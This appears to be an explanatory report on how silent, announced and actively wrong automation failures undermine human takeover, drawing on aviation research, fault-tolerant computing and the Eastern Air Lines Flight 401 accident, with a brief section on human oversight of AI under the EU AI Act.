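# Silent, announced and actively wrong automation failures, and how each defeats human takeover

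## Three ways automation fails and what takeover requires

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did themselves, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude or keeping a car at a safe distance from the one in front. A person usually stays on to watch the machine and to correct or replace it when it fails. This supervisor may be a pilot, a driver, a control-room operator or the user of an AI system. The move from watching to acting is a takeover. In a 1983 passage quoted in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (2022), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge divided the operator's remaining work in much the same way, into monitoring and taking over.

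*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a literature review, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. For example, a driver whose cruise control has worked for years has little reason to be watching it when it fails.

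The difficulty of takeover also depends on how the machine fails. It may stop and sound an alarm, stop without an alarm that anyone notices, or keep running but do the wrong thing.

### The stages of a takeover

Curry and Gai (1976) split the response to a system failure into three functions. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, lists them as detection (noticing that something is wrong), identification (working out what it is) and corrective action (doing something about it that works). McBride, Rogers and Fisk, reviewing how people manage the errors of automated systems, describe almost the same sequence: detecting, understanding and correcting.

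A supervisor can get through one stage and fail at the next. Gawron describes simulator tests from 1968 in which Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail during the final approach to landing. Some pilots noticed the fault but misidentified the affected axis of motion, such as pitch or roll. Some disengaged the wrong axis, and some switched off the whole autopilot.

According to Curry and Gai, such errors arise when a person's mental model of the system doesn't match the real system, or when the person receives too little information or inaccurate information. Different kinds of failure produce these two information problems.

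A good alarm helps with all three stages. US rules for large airliners require alerts to be easy to detect and understand, and to let the crew identify the abnormal condition and determine what action to take, if any. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes these requirements in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

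### Two questions, four combinations

Two questions sort the failures. Does the system signal that it has failed? And does it keep acting?

In an announced failure, the automation stops or hands back control and signals that it has done so. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car for traffic ahead, is an everyday example. According to *Canceling ACC*, a page from a Honda owner's manual, the system beeps and displays a message when certain conditions make it cancel itself. The driver may not know why it cancelled, but knows that they now control the speed.

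In a silent failure, the automation stops or degrades without a signal that the supervisor notices. The same cruise control drops out without a beep, or loud music drowns out the beep, and the driver finds out when the car starts to slow or the gap ahead starts to close. Whether a failure is silent depends on the supervisor as well as the machine, so the same event can be announced for an attentive driver but silent for a distracted one.

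Even a silent failure often gives some indication. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to what plant staff must do by hand after a fire, gives the example of a valve that shuts with no alarm. The only sign is an "open" light going out and a "closed" light coming on. The NRC warns that an operator is more likely to miss such a change and so not respond. The best-known example of a silent failure in aviation is the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, whose crew were busy with another problem when the autopilot stopped holding altitude.

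In an actively wrong failure, the automation keeps acting or advising based on a false picture of the situation. Honda's *How to Use Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a system that uses a radar and a camera to gauge the gap to the vehicle ahead, can brake or apply the throttle depending on that gap, and may fail to detect a given object. If it misses a slower car, it has no gap to respond to and can accelerate towards that car to reach the set speed. There may be no fault message, because no component has broken. The driver still has to brake, even though some researchers would hesitate to call this a failure.

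Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations.

| Kind of failure | Does the system signal it? | Does it keep acting? | Everyday case | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes | No | Cruise control cancels itself with a beep | Identification and correction |
| Silent | No, or nobody notices the signal | No, or only in part | Cruise control drops out and the driver does not realise | Detection |
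| Actively wrong, no alarm | No | Yes | Cruise control accelerates towards a car it has not detected | Detection and identification, with less time for both |
| Actively wrong, with alarms | Yes, though the alarm may point elsewhere | Yes | Cruise control keeps accelerating while a separate collision warning beeps | Identification |

The last row includes real accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail whenever a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. According to the NTSB, there were more than 20 nose-down commands in about the last six minutes.

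The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had been active since take-off, and alerts showed that the left and right readings for airspeed and altitude disagreed. The crew almost certainly knew something was wrong. But those alerts concerned speed, altitude and stall, while the stabilizer was pushing the nose down. A signal can therefore alert a crew to a problem without identifying the fault, or make the fault harder to identify by giving them several other problems to consider first.

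### The time budget

A takeover succeeds only if it finishes in time. The condition is a sum:

time to notice + time to identify + time to correct < time budget

The time budget runs from the start of the failure to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm.

The NRC applies a similar condition to fires in nuclear plants. It counts from when the staff receive the first indication of fire, and requires that the time they need to diagnose the problem and carry out the action, plus a margin for uncertainty, not exceed the time available. If a drill takes 15 minutes and the margin is 100 percent, the plant must still be safe when the action takes 30 minutes. The NRC also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

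However, the NRC starts its clock at the cue, and its diagram includes an earlier period of fire growth that staff may not have detected. The delay between failure and cue hardly matters for an announced failure, because the alarm comes almost immediately. For a silent failure, it can matter more than anything else, because any time that passes before the supervisor notices reduces the time left for the other two stages, and if the supervisor never notices, those stages never begin.

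A made-up example shows how the kinds of failure differ. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 60 metres behind another car doing 20 metres per second, and that hard braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second. Braking comes too late once the gap is shorter than the distance the car would gain on the one ahead while slowing to the same speed.

- If the cruise control drops out and the car coasts, losing half a metre per second every second, the driver has about 6.7 seconds in which to start braking. A beep leaves that figure alone. What it shortens is the part of the 6.7 seconds that goes on noticing.
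- If the system has not detected the slower car and speeds up by one metre per second every second, the driver has about 3.5 seconds.

So an actively wrong system can hurt the supervisor on both sides of the inequality. It gives no warning, which lengthens the time to notice, and it goes on making the situation worse, which shortens the budget. It also adds a step to the correction, because the supervisor has to override or disconnect the system as well as do its job. (There is an exception. Where the wrong output is advice and the supervisor has not yet followed it, nothing gets worse while the supervisor thinks.)

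Even without an alarm, people can notice a failure through its effects, and how quickly they do so depends on those effects. Gawron reports a simulator study by Beringer and Harris (1997) in which 24 pilots faced several malfunctions. When the aircraft suddenly began to roll at 12 to 15 degrees per second, pilots took 1.09 to 4.88 seconds to respond or recognise the problem. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt, drifted slowly, they took 12.7 to 263 seconds. An actively wrong system that moves the aircraft violently may be easier to catch than a silent one that lets it sink gently. The table's last column shows where to expect trouble based on the definitions, but a conspicuous enough effect can make that expectation wrong.

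### Startle, surprise, complacency, automation bias and mode

Startle and surprise can both cause problems on the human side. Startle is a brief bodily reaction, such as a blink and a flinch, to a sudden stimulus, and it can lead to stress if the threat persists. Surprise is discovering that events do not match what one expected. A loud bang can startle someone who saw it coming, while a slow, puzzling drift in an instrument can surprise them without startling them.

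Startle and surprise may also affect a takeover differently. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 professional pilots through eight simulated flights. One included a lightning strike on a night when the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, which was designed to startle more than surprise. In another, the main flight display went black, which the researchers expected to surprise more than startle. While flying, the pilots heard digits and clicked a button to mark each as odd or even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but surprise was not significantly associated with speed.

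That fits the idea that an abrupt alarm can take some thinking time from the supervisor just when they need to start identifying the problem. It is weaker evidence that surprise is harmless, because the pilots rated their own reactions after each flight, and sorting digits is very different from working out why an aircraft is behaving abnormally.

Complacency means checking automation less than its error rate warrants, so that failures and omissions go unnoticed. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), most definitions have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The term is a bit unfair in suggesting laziness, because Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the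 manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Its main effect is to increase the time a person takes to notice a failure.

Automation bias, in the narrow sense, means following automated advice without using available evidence that contradicts it. Researchers often define it more broadly. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. Omission errors overlap heavily with complacency, but the narrow sense describes a different failure.

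A mode is the setting that determines what an automated system controls and how. An autopilot may hold an altitude in one mode and a rate of descent in another. A supervisor who is mistaken about the mode will expect the wrong behaviour and may misread what the system does next.

### The claim about AI

These ideas now appear in the EU's AI Act. Its human-oversight article, given on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, covers high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions automation bias. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them detect anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, override those outputs and stop the system. These abilities are close to detection, identification and correction. The article does not require the system to signal when a particular output is wrong, so detection may depend entirely on the person.

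*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how this could go wrong in medicine. A usually reliable diagnostic model is given a case unlike its training data. It confidently predicts a low risk of malignancy rather than "fail safely", and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives.

Wrong AI outputs often look as confident as right ones, so the supervisor gets no clear sign that a takeover is needed. These errors should therefore defeat human takeover as silent and actively wrong failures of older automation do, mainly by going unnoticed until it is too late to correct them.

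This claim needs testing. It would be doubtful if wrong outputs carried signs that people could use to recognize them, or if their effects usually exposed them in time to act.

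## Theories of why a missing signal matters

A supervisor who hears no alarm may still notice a failure through its effects, such as a car slowing down or an aircraft starting to roll. But automation can remove those effects. Much of it exists to cancel out disturbances, and a controller will cancel the effects of a slowly developing fault as it would those of a gust of wind.

### Faults that a controller hides

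Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic account. A slow fault may be harder to identify than a sudden break because the automatic controller keeps adjusting against it and holds the readings where they should be. Bainbridge called this camouflage, and by the time a trend appears, it may be beyond control.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an autopilot can apply up to 20 units of steering correction, and a fault creates a sideways push that grows by one unit every minute. A pilot flying by hand would feel the push within a minute or so. With the autopilot on, the aircraft holds its heading for 20 minutes and then starts to turn. A pilot who takes over at that point faces a push about 20 times as strong as the one the hand-flying pilot would have noticed.

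The autopilot has lengthened the time budget here, since nothing harmful happens for 20 minutes, but the supervisor doesn't get to use those minutes. An alert when the correction reached five units would give the supervisor 15 of them. Bainbridge similarly proposed that the automatic system should also watch for unusual movements in the variables. She thought that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that designers were wrong to want machines that degrade gracefully, as people do, because gradual decline is hard to monitor.

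In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) describes two flights that fit this pattern. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, leaving the crew too little time to find the cause and act. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

The other flight went better. While feeding all three engines from one fuel tank, the flight engineer noticed the level dropping in another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin window, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and ordered the autopilot switched off. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight.

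Bainbridge thought supervisors could not avoid the problem by watching more closely. Studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

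She saw a deeper difficulty when a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors. Nobody can then check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the computer's decisions.

Having to take over suddenly makes a fault harder to identify as well as to detect. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation, acts on very little information and may be out of practice. If the plant then behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy correction.

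### Is the problem automation or poor feedback?

Norman accepted most of this analysis but argued that the difficulty comes from poor feedback, of which automation is only one cause.

His main evidence is an accident that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and the first officer did not realise. The captain rarely answered the first officer's callouts and often flew low, so silence and a low approach did not seem unusual. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, who was therefore not in a strong position to interrupt.

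Humans can evidently fail silently too. United Airlines had earlier tested the same problem in a simulator by having captains subtly feign incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the situation.

Norman then imagined a captain handing control to a first officer instead of an autopilot, and an engine slowly losing power. The first officer would probably remark on having to correct more and more, and wonder why. That remark would alert the captain long before the first officer could no longer compensate, even if neither of them yet knew the cause.

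The Cape Cod case does show that people can miss a failure without any automation, but Norman's own explanation suggests that automation makes poor feedback more likely. A device can control what it should without telling people what it is doing, so a designer can finish the job without providing that feedback. People need it only when something goes wrong. In practice, Norman's position is fairly close to Bainbridge's, and they disagree mostly about the remedy. Norman thought that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so, because it was intelligent enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed. In a later essay about self-driving cars, he wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

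Norman also recognized that a signal can be effectively missing even when the information is available. In the fuel leak, the autopilot turned the control wheel in front of the pilots. When he took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator, the second officer failed to notice the wheel's position despite having read the incident report. One informal run proves little, but it suggests that putting information somewhere in the cockpit is not enough to make the crew notice it.

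Adding more alarms would not obviously solve the problem. Norman complained that each instrument tended to have its own single threshold and buzzer, which made the alarms numerous and unreliable. He wanted something closer to the chatter of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. A programmer could easily write an alert for excessive rudder correction or for fuel leaving the wrong tank, but the next problem would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To catch problems in general, the automation would have to check its own monitoring.

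### Correct actions for the wrong world

The autopilots in these cases worked correctly, and the fault lay elsewhere in the aircraft. Automation can also do the wrong thing because its information about the world is false. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe such a machine as literal-minded because it cannot detect whether its model matches the world. It does what would be correct if the model were accurate. For example, cruise control that has failed to detect a slower car may speed up, which would be fine if the road were clear.

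This helps explain why no alarm sounds. A system can warn about a discrepancy only if it has something to compare, and its own data may contain none. A person often has more information. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) imagine someone watching the faulty sensor signal in the 737 MAX accidents. That person would see a stall indicated while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and would conclude that the sensor had failed.

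Dekker and Woods use three more terms for what makes such a machine dangerous. It is strong if it has the authority to act without a person approving each step. It is silent if it gives people little feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next. It is difficult to direct if people struggle to change its course after they see that it is going wrong. (Their "silent" describes how a machine communicates, whether it is working or failing. A strong, silent machine can therefore produce what the earlier table calls an actively wrong failure.)

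In the takeover sum, strength shortens the time budget, silence lengthens the time to notice and identify the problem, and difficulty directing the machine lengthens the time to correct it. For example, some automated cars brake for obstacles that are not there, and according to van Paassen and colleagues, the driver has no quick way to override them. The driver may recognize the problem at once but still be unable to correct it quickly.

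A program can also have one of these properties without the other. A program that only gives advice is weak in this sense but may still give very little sign of its errors. Its user has more time, but the extra time helps only if the user has a reason to check.

### Why engineers prefer parts that stop

Computer engineers face a version of the same problem when one machine has to take over from another. They distinguish signalled failures, where a detector identifies the fault and issues a warning, from unsignalled ones. The detector can also raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. In computing, unlike in this report, a "silent" failure means that a component produces no output at all. Engineers often welcome this because it gives other machines no false data to act on.

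The best-behaved kind of broken component is fail-stop. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), requires such a processor to meet three conditions:

- It halts before any other processor can see the result of an error.
- Any other processor can find out that it has halted.
- It keeps part of its data in storage that survives the failure and that the others can read.

For another machine to take over when one halts, it must know that it has to, and it must be able to pick up the work where the first one left it. Human takeovers most obviously lack the second condition. A pilot can't instantly read an autopilot's recent history, and so has to rebuild a picture of the situation, as Bainbridge's operators did by coming in early.

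In a Byzantine failure, at the other extreme, a component may do anything, including sending different false values to different recipients. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), where generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors.

Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. A loyal lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the other lieutenant reports having been told to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the loyal lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. With plain spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so coping with one traitor takes at least four generals.

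Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already shown in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot reach agreement if one of them is faulty, contrary to what was generally assumed. With digital signatures, three are enough, because a faulty processor can no longer misreport what another one sent.

A system needs more copies of a program to survive wrong answers than to survive processors that stop. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), considers a program running as identical copies on several processors, which receive the same requests in the same order. If broken processors stop, *t* + 1 copies can survive *t* failures, because any copy that still answers is correct. If broken processors may send wrong answers, the system needs 2*t* + 1 copies, so that the correct ones always form a majority.

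| Failures to survive | Copies needed if faulty ones stop | Copies needed if faulty ones may send wrong answers and the majority decides | Processors needed to agree through unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Engineers prefer parts that stop when they fail, because a spare can then take over. If a part keeps sending wrong values instead, they conflict with the correct values from other parts, and the system needs extra parts to tell which are correct. Two copies are enough to reveal a fault when they disagree, but without other evidence, it takes a third to show which one to trust.

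A supervisor watching one automated system is in the two-copy position. If their judgement differs from the machine's output, they know there is a problem but not where it lies, and a person who has learned that the machine is usually right may well trust it over themselves. The comparison has limits, because the Byzantine figures cover the worst case, including coordinated faults, and most wrong outputs from automation are far from that extreme. People can also look for evidence elsewhere, as the captain did by sending someone to inspect the wing.

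Real components don't fit neatly into the two groups either. According to Schneider, most real processors are not good approximations of fail-stop ones. Engineers build an approximation by running a program on several processors and halting them all if their results disagree. The guarantee is limited because enough simultaneous failures could disable the error detection too. In the later tutorial, Schneider says that assuming fail-stop behaviour is good enough for most applications, but that it is prudent for systems on which lives depend to tolerate Byzantine failures.

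Stopping is also only a good idea when something else is ready to take over, or when nothing needs to. A factory can often shut down, but an aircraft in flight can't. Bainbridge concluded that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. An announced stop is easier to handle than a continuing error, but it may still happen too fast for a person to respond.

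### Warnings that catch most of the errors

Automated systems commonly warn of some of their failures but not others. A hypothetical example shows how unreliable warnings change the supervisor's task.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A warning flags 15 of the wrong outputs and five correct ones. The other 980 outputs carry no flag, and five of them are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share that is wrong |
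|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 5 | 20 | 3 in 4 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 975 | 980 | 1 in 196 |
| All outputs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

This is a good warning by most standards. It catches three-quarters of the errors, and three-quarters of its flags are right. A supervisor who checks only the flagged outputs can correct 15 errors with 20 checks.

The five remaining errors are now harder to find. Without the warning, one output in 50 was wrong. Among the unflagged outputs, one in 196 is wrong, so a supervisor has to check about four times as many to find each error. At one check a minute, the time between errors rises from about 50 minutes to about three and a quarter hours. Both intervals exceed the half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from the vigilance studies, the second by far more.

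The absence of a flag also becomes a kind of signal. Before, an output with no warning told the supervisor nothing. Now it is real evidence that the output is right, and it is misleading in exactly the five cases that matter. Those five may also be unusually hard to recognise, if whatever made them look normal to the warning system makes them look normal to a person. (The numbers don't prove that part. It depends on how the warning works.)

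Checking less can even be the sensible response. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds any error, and an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to repair. With no warning, checking all 1,000 outputs takes 1,000 minutes, while checking none would lead to 2,000 minutes of repairs, so the supervisor should check everything, and no errors get through.

Once the warning arrives, checking the 980 unflagged outputs would take 980 minutes and save only 500. The supervisor should check only the 20 flagged ones, which brings the total time lost to 520 minutes, roughly half what it was before. However, five errors now get through, up from none.

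By the definition given earlier, this supervisor is not complacent, because they are checking about as much as the error rate warrants. The result is only a problem if an uncaught error does much more harm than they assume, or if the harm falls on someone else. If an uncaught error wasted 10,000 minutes, checking every output would be justified with or without the warning, but catching the errors would then depend on a person staying alert through 980 outputs to find five.

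Partial warnings can still reduce the total number of missed errors. A supervisor who used to catch 12 of the 20 errors missed eight, but would miss only five by correcting every flagged error and ignoring the rest. The warning increases the total only for someone who used to miss fewer than five and who then stops checking unflagged outputs. How much people stop checking has to be measured, and researchers dispute whether expert operators behave like laboratory volunteers in this respect.

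### What counts as an automation failure?

This report has so far treated engine trouble, false sensor data and wrong outputs as roughly the same sort of failure, but researchers disagree about whether they should be grouped together. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of automation failure have been either too narrow or too broad, and that this limits what models of human performance can explain. They review three aviation events that a narrow definition handles badly.

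The definition of "failure" determines which events can test a theory that people respond poorly when automation fails. If only a broken component counts, cruise control accelerating towards a car it hasn't detected is not evidence for or against the theory, but if every unwelcome event counts, almost any result can seem to support it.

Skraaning and Jamieson, as summarised by van Paassen and colleagues, sort automation failures into three groups. Elementary failures are isolated breakdowns of the automation or its components. Systemic failures arise from interactions between equipment, logic or functions. The third group covers failures in the interaction between people and automation. Human slips and wider organisational problems form a separate category.

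Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, objected that this scheme mixes causes with effects. A broken sensor is a cause. A confused pilot is often an effect, and the broken sensor may be what confused them, in which case one event seems to belong in two places. Van Paassen and colleagues make a related point more gently when they describe the categories as based on the visible symptoms of design problems. They offer a complementary scheme based on mechanisms:

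- basic failures, such as a worn part or a dead sensor;
- design-induced failures, where the system works as programmed but defeats its purpose;
- coordination failures, where people and automation work from different information or at different speeds;
- systemic failures, where several automated functions compete for attention or interfere with one another.

Their example of the second is a device on the 737 MAX that opened the cockpit door automatically when cabin pressure failed. When a door plug came off in flight, the cockpit door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Nothing in the device had broken, but its designers had not foreseen the situation.

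Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human-factors research is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. The interface should show, among other things, the automation's current targets, whether it is nearing the limit of what it can handle, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. Such a display would have helped the China Airlines crew, whose autopilot was nearing the limit of the correction it could apply.

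Better display design would help less with a literal-minded machine, because an interface can report that data are invalid only if some part of the system can detect the problem. That takes a second sensor or a check of whether the readings are consistent with each other. Mumaw does ask for broader checks of this kind, but they go well beyond display design.

Endsley's objection weakens the division into announced, silent and actively wrong failures less than it weakens Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme, because the division is based on signals and continued action, whatever the cause. Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 illustrates the difference. Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme classifies it as inadvertent deactivation, which describes how the autopilot came to stop holding altitude. Calling it a silent failure describes what information reached the crew. Both descriptions can be true, and Chiou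 (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that research on human-machine systems benefits from having several definitions.

The hidden engine fault is harder to classify. For most of the flight the autopilot neither stopped nor acted on obviously false information. The case is closest to a silent failure, since the autopilot was using up its reserve with no signal that the crew noticed, but it ended in a violent and obvious roll. The categories therefore work better for stages of an accident than for whole accidents, because a failure can be silent at first and announced later.

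The most serious weakness is the definition of "silent". If a failure counts as silent because the supervisor didn't notice any signal, then silent failures impair detection by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. To test the claim, researchers have to establish what signal was available independently of whether anyone noticed it. In an experiment, they can switch the alert on for one group and off for another. An accident investigator has to reconstruct what the crew could have seen and heard, and can't infer that the signal was poor just because the crew missed it.

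## Accident reports: automation that stopped holding altitude or position unnoticed

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was coming in to land at Miami on the night of 29 December 1972 when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and began working on the problem. About six minutes later the aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011 four months into service, flew into the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board. The nose wheel had been down, but both bulbs in the light had burned out.

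According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the autopilot lost one function, altitude hold, and kept working without it. A common account of the crash is that somebody accidentally disconnected the whole autopilot and nobody noticed. *Lockheed Model L-1011, Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA*, a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, initially attributes the crash to "an inadvertent autopilot disconnection", but gives a more accurate version further down.

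### How Flight 401 lost its altitude

The L-1011's autopilot had two main settings. In command mode it flew the aircraft by itself, following the heading and other targets the pilots had selected. In control wheel steering it held the aircraft's attitude, meaning the angle of its nose and wings, and a pilot could change that attitude by pressing lightly on the control wheel. Altitude hold worked with either setting. A push or pull of about 15 pounds on the wheel cancelled it, and the autopilot went back to holding the nose at a fixed angle.

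An aircraft whose nose stays at the same angle may climb, fly level or sink, depending on its thrust. With altitude hold on, the autopilot adjusts the nose to make up for a change in thrust. In control wheel steering, the autopilot keeps the nose at the same angle, so the aircraft descends if thrust drops.

The flight recorder registered a small downward disturbance 288 seconds before impact, at about the moment the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought a pilot might have cancelled altitude hold by accident. The captain probably pressed on the control wheel as he turned to speak, but nobody could confirm it.

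The aircraft sank 100 feet, and about 30 seconds passed before anyone corrected the loss. By then the controller had asked for a new heading, so the first officer had to use the autopilot's control panel. The nose came up as the aircraft began its turn. Altitude hold stayed off even after the crew corrected the loss. The autopilot still turned the aircraft to the new heading and held that heading, so anyone who judged it by its steering would have thought it was working.

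The fatal descent began about two minutes later, when one or both pilots reduced thrust. The NTSB ruled out the automatic throttle, partly because the three engines did not slow down together. A single motor moving all the levers would have slowed them at the same time. The NTSB believed the pilots reduced thrust deliberately because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted, which would have been sensible if the autopilot had still been holding 2,000 feet.

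| Time | Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:36:04 | 368 | Captain tells the first officer to engage the autopilot |
| 23:37:24 | 288 | Disturbance, followed by a 100-foot loss that the crew corrects |
| 23:39:32 | 160 | First of several thrust reductions |
| 23:40:38 | 94 | Half-second chime as the aircraft passes 1,750 feet |
| 23:41:40 | 32 | Controller asks how things are going |
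| 23:42:05 | 7 | First officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:12 | 0 | Impact |

### The signals in the cockpit

When altitude hold was lost, a light on the panel below the windscreen should have gone out, and the letters "ALT" should have disappeared from a display on each pilot's side. A separate warning, "CMD DISC", indicated a disconnection from command mode, but it did not appear when only altitude hold dropped out, because the autopilot's engage lever stayed where it was.

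The crew were expecting a light to come on, and when it didn't, they spent their last minutes on it. They missed other lights that had gone out because nothing had given them a reason to look at those.

This aircraft's two autopilot computers were also mismatched. Computer A released altitude hold at 15 pounds of pressure and computer B at 20. If A was flying and the captain pressed with, say, 17 pounds, altitude hold would disengage and "ALT" would vanish from the captain's display. It would stay on the first officer's display as a false indication, which is worse than a missing one.

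The NTSB judged that the mismatch was not critical because it believed system B was engaged. In that case, any pressure strong enough to cancel altitude hold would have changed both displays correctly. The NTSB based this belief on pilots' testimony about which system a first officer would normally choose. The recorder data could not confirm this, so the conclusion is reasonable but not certain.

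The clearest signal was the altitude alert. When an L-1011 strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude, a chord sounded once and an amber light flashed continuously. Eastern, however, had its aircraft set up so that the light did not work below 2,500 feet. At 2,000 feet the crew got only the chord, which lasted half a second. (A training film about the accident shows the light flashing. The FAA warns that viewers may wrongly conclude that the crew missed two warnings.)

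The captain and first officer were discussing the light's jammed lens when the chime sounded, and the second officer was in the electronics bay under the floor. Nobody mentioned the chime, and the recorder shows no attempt to climb. The crew had 94 seconds left, far more than a pilot needs to raise the nose and add power.

About a minute later, the approach controller noticed that his radar display showed Flight 401 at 900 feet. The equipment was fairly new and sometimes showed false altitudes for up to three sweeps of the radar, so he didn't assume the reading was correct. He asked the crew, "how are things comin' along out there?" They replied that they would like to come back in, which reassured him, and he gave them a heading for the turn. If he had asked for their altitude, someone would have had to read an altimeter about 30 seconds before the crash.

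The first officer noticed something was wrong 281 seconds after the disturbance and seven seconds before impact, when he asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. Nobody had mentioned the altitude before then. The aircraft was sinking at about 3,000 feet a minute when it hit the ground, which is 350 feet in seven seconds. The control columns were in a nose-up position at impact, so someone had probably begun to pull back on them.

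### Poor monitoring or weak signals?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. The altimeters, vertical speed indicators and other instruments would have shown that the aircraft was not flying level. Company training required one pilot to watch the flight at all times, but the captain had not made sure that anyone was doing so.

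The FAA accepts this but adds that the autopilot's own cues were insufficient for such a major change, and that an accidental mode change should be "compelling and unmistakable" to the crew.

Both views have merit. The NTSB is right that the information was available, and the same crew had noticed the earlier 100-foot loss with the same instruments. But they noticed it around the time a radio call brought the first officer back to the autopilot panel. No similar prompt followed, and the only new signal in the next few minutes lasted half a second. A rule that somebody must always be watching can fail as silently as an autopilot, and this cockpit had no alarm to signal that nobody was watching.

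The NTSB also found that the crew "did not hear" the chime. The evidence for this is that nobody reacted to it. They may have heard it without understanding what it meant, in which case a louder chime might not have helped.

Lack of practice also contributed. The aircraft was in control wheel steering, a mode the crew had learned about in training but that Eastern's rules did not allow pilots to use. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in this mode.

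Despite its verdict on the crew, the NTSB recommended that the amber light flash at any altitude. It also asked the FAA to consider procedures for controllers who notice a marked change in an aircraft's altitude, and to speed up a rule requiring ground-proximity warning devices. Two further recommendations concerned the nose wheel. Seeing it at night required a lamp, but the switch was on the captain's panel, out of reach of the person looking, and the crew seem to have thought the lamp came on automatically. The second officer reported that it was "pitch dark". A switch beside the viewing sight might have ended the distraction before the descent began.

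According to the FAA, Eastern apparently had to change its altitude alerts, and Congress made ground proximity warnings mandatory after another airliner hit a mountain in 1974. The Eastern accident also helped bring about crew resource management, which trains crews to divide up work and speak up in the cockpit. United Airlines was the first to adopt it, in 1981.

### Thirty-three hours of normal-looking positions

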